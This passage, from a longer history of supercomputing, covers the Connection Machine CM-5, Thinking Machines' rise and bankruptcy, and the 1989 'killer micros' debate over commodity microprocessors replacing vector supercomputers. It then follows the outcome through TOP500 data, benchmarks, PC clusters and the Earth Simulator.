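| CM-1 | 65,536 one-bit | None | One |
| CM-2 | 65,536 one-bit | 2,048 chips | One |
| CM-5 | About 16,000 SPARC | Four vector units per processor | One per processor |

The CM-5 also replaced the hypercube with separate networks for data, control and diagnosis, and used a tree structure that Howard Resnikoff, the company's research director, had suggested years earlier. The control network could broadcast a value to every node, make the nodes wait for each other, and add up their results as it carried them. Programmers could therefore keep writing in the data-parallel style, but each node now ran its own copy of the program and could take its own branches, waiting for the others only at set points.

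Thelen's page attributes the change to commercial microprocessors gaining speed much faster than custom hardware could. Taubes adds that standard chips were cheap and could run existing software, and that few customers outside AI cared about the original design. Bell argues that SIMD machines suited only a few very large problems, ran one such job at a time and were extremely slow on scalar code. These reasons are compatible, and only some concern the chips. Even with cheaper one-bit processors, most of the machine would still have been idle when running a program full of branches.

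The CM-5 was only partly a commodity machine. Its custom vector units did most of the arithmetic, and a node's peak of 128 megaflops depended on them. Memory access limited their speed on simple operations. Adding two rows of numbers takes three memory accesses per addition, two to read and one to write, and a node's four units together could make 64 million accesses a second. That allows about 21 million additions a second, a sixth of the peak. Cray's C90, a vector supercomputer, could reach half its peak on the same operation.

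Communication was slow as well. David Culler of Berkeley found that sending and receiving a message on a CM-5 took 3.3 microseconds, plus one microsecond for each word in it. In 3.3 microseconds, a node running at its peak could have done more than 400 calculations. Programs ran well only if each node had a lot to do between messages.

### Profit, ranking and bankruptcy

Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989, $700,000 on revenue of $45 million. Sales reached about $65 million in 1990, making the company the market leader in parallel supercomputers. Thelen quotes a count of about 35 CM-2s installed. Defence money supported many of the sales.

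The standard chips that Thinking Machines had chosen for the CM-5 weren't ready, so it shipped some machines with an earlier, slower generation. Taubes reports that the CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when the company announced it. Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992.

Yet the CM-5 became one of the fastest computers in the world. The largest, a 1,024-node machine at Los Alamos, topped the first TOP500 list in June 1993. MIT's CM-5, with only 128 processors, was the 17th most powerful computer in the world when MIT acquired it that year, according to MIT News (1997). Programs competing for the 1993 Bell Prize passed 60 gigaflops, and Bell, by then the company's harshest critic, was pleased that users were getting about half of the CM-5's peak speed.

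Thinking Machines then went bankrupt in August 1994. The Computer History Museum's *Thinking Machines Corporation (TMC)* gives the year as 1993, but the company's press release and Taubes give 1994.

### Bell's case for waiting

Bell had argued in 1992 that governments should not buy the largest machines of this type, which he called ultracomputers. They linked thousands of computers and cost $50 million to $300 million, while a large supercomputer normally cost about $30 million. The US government wanted a machine that could run at a teraflop, or a trillion operations a second. Bell thought it could buy one at the normal price if it waited three years.

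At peak speed, the CM-5 performed about 4,300 operations a second for each dollar of its price, so a teraflop would have cost around $230 million in 1992. Bell expected microprocessors to get 60% faster each year, or about four times faster in three years. That alone would cut the price to about $57 million. He expected much of the remaining reduction to come from competition among some twenty manufacturers.

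He also doubted that buyers could use what they were paying for. By Amdahl's law, keeping 1,000 processors busy even half the time requires a program that is 99.9% parallel, far above the 65% that Amdahl had thought typical. Customers could get around this limit by choosing bigger problems. Intel's Delta, a rival machine, reached 14 of its 20 gigaflops on matrices about 25,000 numbers wide. But Bell wrote that machines with several thousand processing elements delivered negligible performance on matrices 1,000 wide, which were typical of supercomputer work. Customers would also have to rewrite their programs for hardware that would be obsolete in three years. He wanted the government to spend the money on training and software to prepare people for the cheaper machines.

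Bell was roughly right about the price. *1995 Observations on Supercomputing Alternatives* (Bell, 1996) describes a machine that Sandia National Laboratories had ordered from Intel the previous September. The machine, due in late 1996, would provide 1.8 teraflops of peak speed for $45.6 million, using 9,072 processors of a type made for personal computers. That is about 39,000 operations a second per dollar, nine times the CM-5's figure. The teraflop arrived somewhat later than Bell had forecast, but a government that waited would have saved a great deal of money.

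Bell was wrong about which design would win. He had favoured machines whose processors all share one memory, and in 1992 he described a computer from Kendall Square Research as the likely blueprint. He consulted for that company, which also filed for bankruptcy. In 1996 he admitted that his forecast for shared memory had been optimistic.

Another objection to waiting was that somebody has to learn how to program such machines before they are cheap. Bell partly agreed. In *Gordon Bell Makes His Case*, an interview with McCormack (1993), he said he would rather buy eight machines with 128 nodes each than one with about 1,000, because more students and scientists could then work on parallel problems.

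Hillis replied in the same issue that customers kept buying more Connection Machines, that users queued for time on them, and that the machines did more than vector computers at a lower cost. Bell thought a budget of $10 million to $30 million would buy about the same amount of finished work with either a parallel machine or a vector computer, even if the parallel machine's peak speed was eight times as high. Neither man gave measurements of a whole laboratory's workload, and McCormack noted that little data existed. Users of the big machines at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge told him it was too early to judge.

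Bell and Hillis had already bet on the question. In 1992, Bell described the bet as being about whether traditional supercomputers or massively parallel ones would be providing more computing by 1995, measured in operations per month. The bet is well documented, but the result comes second-hand from Miya (2009), *IBM and Amdahl*, a list of answers for an online discussion group, which cites a January 1996 magazine article for the fact that Bell won and Hillis paid. Miya summarizes the terms a little differently, as a contest over performance and market share between machines with separate memories and machines with a shared one.

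### Failing with standard chips

Thinking Machines made its first profit selling machines with custom one-bit processors, and it went bankrupt after switching to commodity SPARC chips. Its record doesn't fit the simple explanation that commodity microprocessors were better than custom ones.

Thinking Machines would probably have sold even fewer machines if it had kept the old design and built a CM-3 with better one-bit processors. The CM-200 had shown that the one-bit processors limited performance, and by 1990 Intel's machines already offered more speed per dollar on at least one demanding program. Switching to standard processors reduced the company's design costs, but it also removed much of what had made its machines different, because everyone could buy such processors. Thinking Machines then had to compete on its network, its vector units and its software against Intel, which made its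 own microprocessors, and IBM, which had its own workstations to build on.

Bell predicted in 1993 that even the network would not remain an advantage for long. He said these machines were made of simple computers and a fast switch, and that manufacturers would soon sell fast switches as ordinary products. *The Supercomputer Class Evolution* (Bell, 2013) lists dozens of companies, many of which had used standard microprocessors, that disappeared in the search for a way to build parallel computers.

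The CM-5 used commodity processors, but Bell still judged it "fundamentally special-purpose" because it was designed for large, highly parallel jobs. He recalled asking Hillis whether he had taken the screens off the workstations. With the screens on, Bell explained, a customer whose program wouldn't run in parallel would at least have owned a lot of workstations.

Thinking Machines had more success with its software. It began adapting its parallel programs, including tools for searching very large databases, to other manufacturers' computers. By November 1995 it had reported four profitable quarters in a row.

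## What did the "killer micros" argument of 1989 say, and what was said against it?

In October 1989, two years before Thinking Machines announced the CM-5, Eugene Brooks predicted that commodity microprocessors would take over the supercomputer market. Brooks was a computational physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the biggest users of supercomputers. He made his case on comp.arch, an online discussion group about computer design, where people who built, sold and used supercomputers argued with him for months.

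His main target was the vector supercomputer. It was harder to replace than a Lisp machine because much of its price went toward very fast access to a large memory, which the microprocessors of 1989 didn't have.

### Pipelines and vector registers

To add two floating-point numbers, circuits have to line them up, add them and adjust the result. A pipelined adder has separate circuits for each step, so a new pair of numbers can enter before earlier pairs have finished. If the work is split into six steps of one clock cycle each, the first sum takes six cycles and another comes out every cycle after that. Sixty-four sums then take 69 cycles instead of 384. With only four pairs the speedup is smaller, 9 cycles instead of 24, which is why vector machines needed long rows of numbers.

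An ordinary processor has trouble keeping a pipeline full. For each pair of numbers, it needs separate instructions to load them, add them, store the sum, advance a counter and jump back to the start of the loop. A vector machine does the same work for a whole row with a few instructions.

The earliest vector machines, from Texas Instruments and Control Data, streamed numbers from memory through the arithmetic circuits and back to memory. According to Espasa, Valero and Smith's *Vector Architectures* (1998), this long pipeline took many cycles to fill, and both machines were slow on scalar code. Control Data's scalar computer, the 7600, was generally much faster on all but the most highly vectorized problems. The Cray-1 instead had eight vector registers inside the processor, each holding 64 numbers. A program could load a row of numbers once and use it in several operations before storing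 anything, which suited a memory path that could carry only one number per cycle.

### 24 bytes per clock cycle

Vector registers don't help much when a program uses each number only once. Adding two long rows of numbers takes two reads and a write per sum, as on the CM-5. Each 64-bit number is 8 bytes, so one adder needs 24 bytes of memory traffic per clock cycle to stay busy. The Cray-1 could move only 8 bytes per cycle, so it could finish an addition only every third cycle. The Cray Y-MP of 1988 could do both reads and the write in a single 6-nanosecond cycle, or 4 billion bytes a second for each of its eight processors.

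A memory chip needs time to recover between accesses, so designers interleaved the memory. They divided it into banks and put consecutive numbers in different banks, so that some could respond while others recovered. Hugh LaMaster of NASA's Ames Research Center wrote in the comp.arch discussion that the Y-MP had eight banks for each path to memory. If each of the eight processors had four paths, three for arithmetic and one for input and output, the machine needed 256 banks. Espasa and colleagues give a range of 256 to 1,024 banks for vector supercomputers, which also used the fastest memory chips available.

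All this data also had to move in and out of the processor. Espasa and colleagues estimate that moving 20 billion bytes a second would require about 1,200 pins on a typical chip package for the data alone. Manufacturers therefore spread each processor over many chips, which was expensive.

Microprocessors relied on a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. This works well when a program keeps returning to the same few thousand numbers, but not when it sweeps through rows of numbers far larger than the cache. John McCalpin, a supercomputer user at Florida State University and later the University of Delaware, collected measurements of the difference. In an October 1991 message quoted in Vasilevsky's *CM2 data for stream code* (1991), he wrote that most microprocessors moved around 1 byte per cycle, while an eight-processor Y-MP moved up to 160, or 20 per processor. The Y-MP's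 cycles were also shorter, so each of its processors could move about 130 times as much data per second as a 25 MHz microprocessor.

### Brooks's prediction

Brooks first argued that custom processors were "doomed" in the market for scalar code, because the best microprocessors already ran it faster than any supercomputer and were still improving. His evidence included a program that ran faster on Intel's new i860 chip, with an immature compiler, than on a Cray X-MP with a mature one. Shahin Kahn of Cornell objected that the X-MP was no longer Cray's best machine. Brooks, who used both the X-MP and the newer Y-MP, answered that the Y-MP was only about 30% faster on such programs.

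Brooks expected microprocessors to win on vector code within five years. The newest ones already had pipelined arithmetic and could overlap several memory accesses, and he thought memory makers would soon build interleaving into their chips. Supercomputers would then consist of hundreds or thousands of commodity microprocessors and hundreds of commodity disks. The manufacturer would design little more than the network between the processors and the error correction for the disks. His model for the disks was the Data Vault, the Connection Machine's storage system.

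Eric Raymond, another participant, argued on economic grounds that "speed goes where the volume market is". Companies that sold chips in huge numbers had the most incentive and money to get as much speed as possible from the available manufacturing technology, and they could spread the development costs over all those sales. Raymond said he had published this argument in 1986. He said it had already proved true of Lisp machines, and he expected supercomputer companies to follow LMI, a Lisp machine maker, out of business.

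Brooks coined the phrase "killer micros". The header of McCalpin's reply of 14 October 1989 shows that Brooks's post had the subject line "ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS", and two days later another participant called it Brooks's phrase. A 1995 editorial in Microprocessor Report, a trade newsletter, credits it to Eugene Miya instead. Brooks also used it as the title of a talk at a Supercomputing conference. Some accounts date the talk to November 1989 and others to 1990, both after the phrase appeared on comp.arch.

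### The workload objection

Robert Colwell of Multiflow, a company that built computers with custom processors, accepted Brooks's claim about scalar code but thought it proved little. If supercomputer designers had wanted the fastest scalar machine, he wrote, they would have used caches and left out the vector hardware and interleaved memory. They wanted a machine that ran vector code very well and other code well enough that Amdahl's law didn't ruin the result. In his view, nobody could say that microprocessors had superseded supercomputers without specifying the workload. Colwell also argued that demanding vector work made supercomputers expensive. To win this business, microprocessor companies would have to pay for similar memory or persuade customers to do without the performance.

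Benchmarks rated a workstation with a MIPS R2000 processor at 12 to 14 times the speed of a MicroVAX, a small DEC computer. When Philip Naecker, a consultant, used the workstation for real work with simple floating-point routines, he got about half the performance he expected. He blamed the memory system, especially the cache.

Participants disagreed about what a typical supercomputer program was. Kahn wanted everyone to stop using the small version of Linpack, a benchmark that solves 100 equations in 100 unknowns, because it gave vector machines too little to work on. McCalpin, who defended supercomputers on most other points, replied that the machines' poor results on it were "entirely typical" of what users got. Many of the programs he saw had shorter rows than Linpack's average of 66 numbers and contained a lot of scalar code.

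Bell's *Technical Computing Alternatives*, published that December, shows how much the choice of workload mattered. It lists a peak of 2,667 megaflops for an eight-processor supercomputer, or about 333 per processor. On a well-tuned program solving 1,000 equations, the machine reached 2,144 megaflops, 80% of its peak. On the Livermore Fortran Kernels, a mixed set of loops from scientific programs, each processor averaged 19 megaflops, less than 6% of its peak. Colwell was right that the workload had to be specified, but for many users, specifying it would have supported Brooks.

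### Who would pay for the bandwidth?

McCalpin (1989), in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, asked whether an ordinary microprocessor would ever use 24 bytes per cycle on code that wasn't vectorized. If not, its maker had a strong financial reason to leave the extra bandwidth out. This is a serious problem for Raymond's argument, because in a mass market chipmakers provide the kinds of speed that most customers will pay for, and most customers in 1989 weren't adding long rows of numbers.

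Gregory Woodbury, who ran computers at Duke University, replied that a microprocessor didn't need the full bandwidth to benefit from vector hardware. Many ordinary programs contained some vector work, and even a partial improvement would be welcome. His argument made it plausible that the mass market would pay for some vector capability, but didn't show that a microprocessor would match a Cray.

LaMaster thought the missing part was an interleaved memory that several processors could use at once. He wanted one built from at most three kinds of chip and cheap enough for a $100,000 computer. Even that memory would supply data fast enough for only one Cray-like processor, or for four microprocessors that each needed one number per cycle. He asked how anyone would connect it to the processors without a Cray-sized bundle of connectors. Brooks admitted that the best way to connect processors and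 memory was still a research question.

### Could anyone program a thousand of them?

McCalpin doubted that commodity chips would work well in large groups. Manufacturers were designing the chips for computers with two to four processors, and the market for parallel supercomputers was too small to influence those designs. He called the software for parallel supercomputers "depressingly immature". He also thought that users who couldn't vectorize their programs would find it even harder to divide them among a thousand processors.

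Brooks answered that chips designed to work in small groups would still give about 90% of the best possible performance in large ones, which he considered good enough. He worried more about their 32-bit addresses, which can distinguish only about 4 billion bytes. With 32 megabytes for each processor, a shared memory would reach that limit at 128 processors. He thought computers with four processors would never need longer addresses, so supercomputer builders would have to beg chipmakers for them. He thus partly conceded McCalpin's point about who controlled the designs.

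His best reply to the software objection was a program from his own laboratory. It simulated radiation by following particles through a material and choosing what happened to each one at random. Because different particles needed different calculations, the vector version computed many results that it then discarded, much as processors sat idle on the Connection Machine when a program branched. After a painful rewrite, vector hardware made the program at most twice as fast on a Cray X-MP.

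The same problem was easy to program for a Sequent Symmetry, a computer with 30 microprocessors, because each processor could work on its own particles. The program ran 24 times as fast as on one processor, so by Amdahl's law more than 99% of it ran in parallel. It also ran 2.8 times as fast as on the X-MP, on hardware that cost much less. This disproves the general claim that code unsuited to vector machines is also unsuited to parallel ones. But simulations of independent particles are unusually easy to divide up, so the example is a poor guide to how many other programs would work as well.

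Michael Golan of Princeton doubted that the builders of parallel machines could keep up with single processors, which became two to four times as fast every few years. Brooks agreed that using two processors wasn't worth much trouble when next year's chip would be twice as fast, but he said a gain of a hundred or a thousand times was worth it. Horace Dediu of GTE Laboratories added that a parallel machine could use the new chips too.

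Chris Moriondo of Data General pointed out that the cost of a network giving every processor access to a shared memory grows faster than the number of processors, so a large enough machine would consist almost entirely of network. Brooks replied that with switching chips that have eight inputs and eight outputs, 512 processors need three layers of switches and 4,096 need four. He first counted four chips for every processor, but soon corrected this to four for every eight processors and concluded that the network would probably account for no more than half of the machine's cost.

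McCalpin still didn't expect such machines to compete with Cray in the next five years, because too few people would be able to use them. Livermore had started a Massively Parallel Computing Initiative to make them useful for a broad range of programs within three years. Brooks wrote the entry on the initiative in the laboratory's research report for 1992, *Laboratory Directed Research & Development FY 1992*.

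### 1.2 hours a day

Most supercomputer users had to share a machine. George Seibel of the University of California, San Francisco, argued that this undermined the idea of a market for speed at any price, because a laboratory willing to pay any price would buy another machine as soon as two jobs had to share a processor.

McCalpin worked out what sharing meant for his own research. His programs ran more than 100 times as fast on an ETA-10G, a vector supercomputer, as on a workstation with a 25 MHz MIPS R3000 processor. He needed hundreds of hours on the ETA, so the workstation would have taken over a year. But the new Ardent Titan, a workstation with vector hardware, was only 20 times slower than the ETA. A Titan of his own could run all day, doing as much work as the ETA did in

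24 hours / 20 = 1.2 hours

The supercomputer would finish his work sooner than the Titan only if he could get more than 1.2 hours a day on it.

The same calculation works for any performance lead. The ETA was 100 times as fast as the R3000 workstation, so it needed to be available for only about 14 minutes a day. As a lead shrinks, the user needs a larger share of the supercomputer to justify waiting for it. Bell, then chief scientist at Stardent, which sold the Titan, wrote that the machine's speed had doubled in 18 months while its price fell. A supercomputer took at least three years to develop, and more likely five to seven. If the Titan's speed doubled again, McCalpin's threshold would rise to 2.4 hours a day.

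### Price and performance

Brooks put the price of a Y-MP at about $3 million per processor. For $60,000 he could get a microprocessor system with 64 megabytes of memory that matched one Y-MP processor on his own programs, so the same money would buy 50 such systems. But the microprocessors' advantage depended heavily on the kind of program, and even Brooks's own estimates for vector code varied.

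| Kind of program | Cheaper machine | Work per dollar, compared with a supercomputer | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Workstation with an R3000 or i860 | About 70 times as much | Brooks, October 1989 |
| Highly vectorized | Workstation with an R3000 or i860 | 3 to 7 times as much | Brooks, October 1989 |
| Highly vectorized | Silicon Graphics 4D/280 | About the same | LaMaster, October 1989 |
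| Fully vectorized | MIPS R6000 machine | About the same | Brooks, December 1989 |
| Fully vectorized | MIPS R6000 machine | About half as much | McCalpin, December 1989 |
| McCalpin's own program | Stardent 3000 vector workstation | More than 3 times as much | McCalpin, December 1989 |
| Livermore Fortran Kernels | Titan with two processors | About 10 times as much | Bell, December 1989 |

LaMaster was sceptical before he made his estimate. He had heard inflated claims about microprocessors for 15 years, and only the day before he had written that supercomputers were still cheaper for vector work. When he redid the calculation, he found a big change and joked that it looked like the attack of the killer micros.

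In December Brooks conceded that a Y-MP processor was about 30 times as fast as the R6000 on fully vectorized code, for about 30 times the cost. McCalpin replied in *Re: The Killer Micro From Hell* that equal value for money didn't help someone with a very large job. By his figures, a job that took 100 hours on an eight-processor Y-MP would take 59 weeks on the microprocessor. Brooks's ratio implies about 138 weeks.

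Brooks also compared hourly costs. A $40,000 microprocessor system thrown away after a year would cost only about $5 per hour of computing, while low-priority time on a Y-MP cost $250 an hour. The $5 figure assumes that the system runs day and night. If it is busy a tenth of the time, each useful hour costs about $46, which is still much less than the Y-MP for a scalar program that runs equally fast on both machines. But Brooks estimated that the Y-MP was 72 times as fast as an R3000 on fully vectorized code. A job that took one hour on the Y-MP, for $250, would then take 72 hours on the R3000 and cost about $3,300.

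By March 1990 the argument had turned to idle computers. Ed Hamrick worked for Convex, which sold smaller and cheaper vector computers for departments to share. In *Re: Killer Micros and vectorized code* (1990), he recommended centralizing computers until people used 50% to 80% of their capacity. Brooks had mentioned 300 workstations that were getting little use, and Hamrick wanted Livermore to publish the figures. Brooks agreed that computers should be shared, but he thought it "pretty foolish" to defend custom processors this way, since microprocessors could be shared too, by putting many of them in one box in the computer room.

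Hamrick made a better argument about cost. He wrote that processors were a very small part of the cost of a shared departmental computer, and that the design of the memory system mattered most for both cost and performance. He asked Brooks to guess what Alliant, a competitor, paid for the eight i860 chips in its $500,000 machine. If processors make up a tenth of such a machine's cost, getting them free would save only $50,000. Commodity processors would therefore make supercomputers much cheaper only if builders could also use commodity memory, or if customers' programs could manage with less memory bandwidth.

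Hamrick accepted the direction of the technology and expected every computer company to put its designs on a small number of chips eventually. His concern was timing, because a company that did so too early would have to leave out circuits that didn't yet fit.

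## What happened to vector supercomputers after 1989?

Brooks had given commodity microprocessors until October 1994 to beat vector supercomputers on vector code. For most of that time the vector business kept growing. Researchers at the University of Mannheim counted each year, until 1992, the vector supercomputers installed worldwide, and Strohmaier and colleagues reproduce the figures.

| Year | Cray | Control Data | Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC | Total |
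|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 148 | 34 | 53 | 235 |
| 1988 | 178 | 45 | 77 | 300 |
| 1989 | 235 | 62 | 107 | 404 |
| 1990 | 248 | 24 | 141 | 413 |
| 1991 | 268 | – | 179 | 447 |
| 1992 | 305 | – | 225 | 530 |

Cray kept roughly 60% of the market throughout. Japanese companies took over Control Data's share, so at first Japanese competition threatened the American makers more than microprocessors did.

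### What became of the makers

Control Data closed ETA six months before Brooks's post, so killer micros were not the cause. ETA's largest model had a peak speed of 10 gigaflops, well above the competing Cray, but by then many customers cared as much about standard software as about speed. ETA used CMOS, the inexpensive kind of circuit found in microprocessors, and its rivals later switched to it too. It cooled its fastest models with liquid nitrogen. Cray Research at the time used ECL, which was somewhat faster but cost much more.

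Cray Research used ECL in its top vector machines up to and including the T90 of 1995, which had up to 32 processors and a peak speed of 58 gigaflops. Strohmaier and colleagues blame the T90's commercial failure on the poor value of ECL. The company's cheaper CMOS model, the J90, had a peak speed of only 200 megaflops per processor, not much more than the best microprocessors.

By then Cray Research was also selling microprocessor machines. In 1993 it began installing the T3D, which connected DEC's Alpha chips through a network Cray designed. Its successor, the T3E, came out in 1996, just before Silicon Graphics bought the company. By June 1997, six of the top ten computers in the TOP500 were T3Es.

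Seymour Cray kept trying to build the fastest single processor. At Cray Computer he used gallium arsenide chips, made in the company's own factory, instead of silicon ones. The company delivered one machine but, according to Microprocessor Report, never sold any. Stephen Chen, who had designed the Cray X-MP, also left Cray Research to build faster custom processors. IBM backed him, but he ran out of money before selling a machine. By October 1995 he had a new company, which built servers from Intel's Pentium Pro, a chip meant for personal computers.

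Convex, Hamrick's employer, aimed for a third of a Cray's speed at a tenth of the price and sold more than 500 of its vector machines. In 1994 it introduced a parallel computer built from Hewlett-Packard microprocessors, and Hewlett-Packard then bought the company. Strohmaier and colleagues date the purchase to 1994, but Microprocessor Report still described it as pending in October 1995.

Of the 14 major supercomputer companies of the early 1990s, only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and IBM lasted the decade on their own. Three of the four made vector machines. Many of the companies that had bet on microprocessors also disappeared, and Intel gave up its general supercomputer business in 1996. A company's survival is therefore weak evidence that its design was better.

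### From two thirds of the TOP500 to about a quarter

The Mannheim researchers stopped counting vector machines because the count no longer described the market, and helped start the TOP500 instead. It ranks computers by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a system of linear equations of whatever size the owner chooses. On the first list, in June 1993, 156 of the 500 systems (31%) were massively parallel machines, including SIMD machines like the CM-2. Cray's systems made up 40% of the list and 60% of its vector systems, so about two thirds of the systems listed were vector machines.

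The share then fell quickly. Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues (1997), in *Changing technologies of HPC*, found that the number of systems using ECL chips dropped from 332 in mid-1993 to 79 at the end of 1996. By then 342 systems, or 68%, used off-the-shelf processors. Conventional parallel vector machines made up slightly more than 20%. That figure excludes Fujitsu's newer machines, which linked vector processors with separate memories. But only 139 systems used either ECL or custom CMOS processors, so vector machines of every kind can't have been more than 28% of the list.

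Microprocessors took longer to win at the top of the TOP500 list. Thinking Machines' CM-5s held the first four places in June 1993, but five of the top ten systems were vector machines. In June 1994 a machine at Sandia with Intel i860 processors took first place at 143 gigaflops. Its main rival was the Numerical Wind Tunnel, which Fujitsu and Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory had built from vector processors. The Wind Tunnel was first on four of the seven lists from November 1993 to November 1996 and second on the other three.

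ASCI Red, the machine Sandia had ordered from Intel, took first place in June 1997 and was the first computer to exceed a teraflop on Linpack. It was close to what Brooks had described, thousands of mass-market processors joined by a special network. Microprocessor-based machines took all top ten places in November 1998, nine years after his prediction. By June 2001 every vector system left on the list was Japanese, according to TOP500 (2001).

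### Tests on vector programs

Linpack favors microprocessors more than most benchmarks do. The US National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) estimates that it exaggerates the real performance of commodity machines, relative to custom ones, by at least a factor of two. Tests using the kinds of programs customers run are better evidence, and NASA's Ames Research Center published the results of one in November 1994, a month after Brooks's deadline.

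In *Compute Server Performance Results*, Stockdale and Barton (1994) compared single processors on 32 highly vectorized programs, including airflow simulations from the center's users. They weighted the results to resemble the center's workload, and manufacturers could tune the programs for their own machines.

| Processor | Price | Speed after tuning (megaflops) | Operations a second per dollar, untuned | Operations a second per dollar, tuned |
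|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray C90 | $2,750,000 | 460 | 160 | 170 |
| IBM RS/6000 590 workstation | $110,000 | 52 | 260 | 470 |
| Silicon Graphics R8000 | $105,000 | 32 | 220 | 300 |
| Hewlett-Packard 9000/755 workstation | $110,000 | 11 | 71 | 100 |
| Convex C3280 | $325,000 | 22 | 65 | 66 |

The C90 was still nearly nine times as fast as the IBM workstation, but it cost 25 times as much. The IBM therefore did 2.8 times as much work per dollar on tuned programs and 1.6 times as much on untuned ones. In 1989 Brooks had claimed a factor of three to seven for microprocessors on highly vectorized code. The advantage did appear, but it came later and was smaller than he had claimed. The Hewlett-Packard workstation, however, was worse value than the C90. Convex could not compete with the IBM workstation, since its vector processor cost three times as much and ran less than half as fast.

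Peak speeds would have been misleading. The IBM's peak speed per dollar was about seven times the C90's, but it reached only a fifth of its peak on these programs, while the C90 reached almost half.

Matching a 16-processor C90 would have taken

16 × 460 / 52 ≈ 142 workstations

at a cost of about $15.6 million, against $44 million for the Cray. With untuned programs it would have taken about 250 workstations and $28 million. This works only for a laboratory with many separate jobs, because each workstation runs its own. A user with one enormous job would still have wanted the Cray. Tuning also took effort. IBM changed 17 of the programs, and in one of them it changed half of the lines.

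Two years later, the comparison looked better for vector machines. In *NAS Parallel Benchmark (Version 1.0) Results 11-96*, Saini and Bailey (1996) collected manufacturers' best times on eight standard problems representing the work done at Ames. For three simulated airflow programs, LU, SP and BT, they also divided speed by list price. The table gives speed per million dollars, with speed measured relative to one C90 processor.

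| Machine | Processors | LU | SP | BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Graphics Origin2000 | Microprocessor | 5.21 | 5.11 | 7.01 |
| Fujitsu VPP300 | Vector, CMOS | 3.74 | 5.89 | 7.51 |
| Fujitsu VX | Vector, CMOS | 2.93 | 6.03 | 5.26 |
| Cray T3E | Microprocessor | 3.05 | 2.87 | 3.76 |
| IBM RS/6000 SP | Microprocessor | 2.98 | 3.36 | 3.80 |
| NEC SX-4 | Vector, CMOS | 2.00 | 3.76 | 3.98 |

Fujitsu's vector machines led on two of the three programs, and NEC's did slightly better than Cray's microprocessor machine on the same two. Seven years after Brooks's post, a vector machine could still be the better buy for this kind of work if its maker used CMOS. Much of the early 1990s evidence against vector processors reflected the cost of ECL.

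American laboratories soon had little chance to act on these results. In the mid-1990s the US government supported American manufacturers in a trade case accusing Japanese companies of selling supercomputers in the United States at unfairly low prices. According to the National Research Council, the case forced these companies out of the American market until 2003. The TOP500 counts for the late 1990s therefore partly reflect trade policy.

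### Clusters of PCs

The machines that beat vector supercomputers most decisively on price had almost no specialized parts. Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker built the first Beowulf cluster at NASA in 1994 by connecting ordinary PCs over an ordinary network and running the free Linux operating system. By 2000, a 32-node Beowulf with a fast Myrinet network cost about $100,000, according to Christopher Lazou, a supercomputing consultant writing for HPCwire.

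Lazou found early Linux clusters unreliable, especially when beginners built them, and noted that quoted prices often left out assembly labour. Linux also lacked many functions that supercomputer centres needed. Prototypes with 32 processors compared well with a Cray T3E, but larger ones did not. On a problem with sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero, a 16-processor NEC SX-5 sustained 126.5 of its peak 128 gigaflops. Lazou estimated that a machine with ordinary processors would need a peak speed of about a teraflop to match it.

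That is eight times the SX-5's peak. He also wrote that a traditional supercomputer typically cost about five times as much as a commodity system. If he meant systems with the same peak speed, the SX-5 was still the cheaper way to solve this problem. But the problem was close to ideal for a vector machine, and most customers had less demanding work.

Lazou expected the software troubles to be temporary, and he was right. *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) reports that the number of clusters in the TOP500 rose from 7 in November 1999 to 294 in November 2004. Companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard had started to sell clusters ready-made. Over almost the same period, the number of systems with Intel processors rose from 6 to 318. Strohmaier and colleagues attribute this second increase mainly to the Pentium 4, which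 had a much faster connection to memory and full support for 64-bit floating-point numbers.

Industrial customers bought clusters once they had programs that needed little communication between processors. For such programs, clusters delivered roughly ten times as much performance for the money. For others, slow communication over the network was a serious problem. Ethernet was cheap but took around 100 microseconds to deliver a message, while a decade earlier a CM-5 had needed 3.3 microseconds to send and receive one. Faster networks such as Myrinet came close to the networks of some purpose-built parallel machines. By 2004 fast switches were ordinary products, as Bell had predicted.

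The National Research Council sorted the TOP500 by how much of each machine was custom. In the early 1990s, hybrids with commodity processors and a custom network, such as the CM-5, replaced fully custom machines. Systems made entirely of commodity parts first appeared on the list in 1997, became common in 2001 and 2002, and made up more than 60% of it by June 2004. The average Linpack speed of fully custom machines still grew by 94% a year, compared with 111% for all-commodity systems and 73% for hybrids. These figures include growth in the number of processors, so they don't measure progress in the chips alone.

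### The Earth Simulator

In 2002 the fastest computer in the world was a vector machine. Five years earlier John Hennessy, who had measured Lisp on the MIPS-X chip in the 1980s, had predicted that vector machines would vanish within five or ten years.

Hajime Miyoshi, who had also worked on the Numerical Wind Tunnel, led the development of the Earth Simulator, and NEC built it in Japan to model the global climate. According to *Five Trends*, a set of presentation slides, it had 640 nodes, each with eight vector processors and 16 gigabytes of shared memory, for a total of 5,120 processors, 10 terabytes of memory and a peak speed of about 40 teraflops. It reached 35.8 teraflops on Linpack, nearly 90% of its peak. More than a year later, the second-fastest computer, a machine with Alpha microprocessors at Los Alamos, reached 13.9 teraflops.

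Linpack suits almost any large computer, but the Earth Simulator was also unusually efficient on many scientific applications. That efficiency alarmed American researchers, who had spent a decade adapting business technology, and led to the National Research Council's study.

Strohmaier and colleagues put the cost of the Earth Simulator at about $500 million, including a special building, or roughly $12 million per teraflop of peak speed. ASCI Red had cost about $25 million per teraflop six years earlier. If speed per dollar had doubled every two years after that, a 2002 machine would have cost about $3 million per teraflop. The Earth Simulator cost four times that, although the comparison overstates the difference because the $500 million also paid for development. Some Japanese scientists resented the project for taking money from other research.

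According to the slides, "rearranging commodity parts can't match this performance". The Earth Simulator held first place on Linpack for two and a half years. In November 2004 it lost to an unfinished version of IBM's BlueGene/L, which used large numbers of slow, power-saving processors of a type developed mainly for embedded devices. The slides were partly right, because BlueGene/L still needed several special networks.

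Hennessy's forecast was wrong as stated, but it described the market well. Cray, independent again, released new vector machines in 2003 and 2005, according to ADMIN's *A Brief History of Supercomputers*. But the National Research Council called it the only American company still making them, and a financially weak one. NEC introduced another model, the SX-9, in 2007, at the end of Hennessy's ten years. In 2017 NEC's vector supercomputer became an accelerator, as the Lisp machine had in 1988. The company announced the SX-Aurora TSUBASA, which has its vector processor on a card that plugs into an ordinary server.

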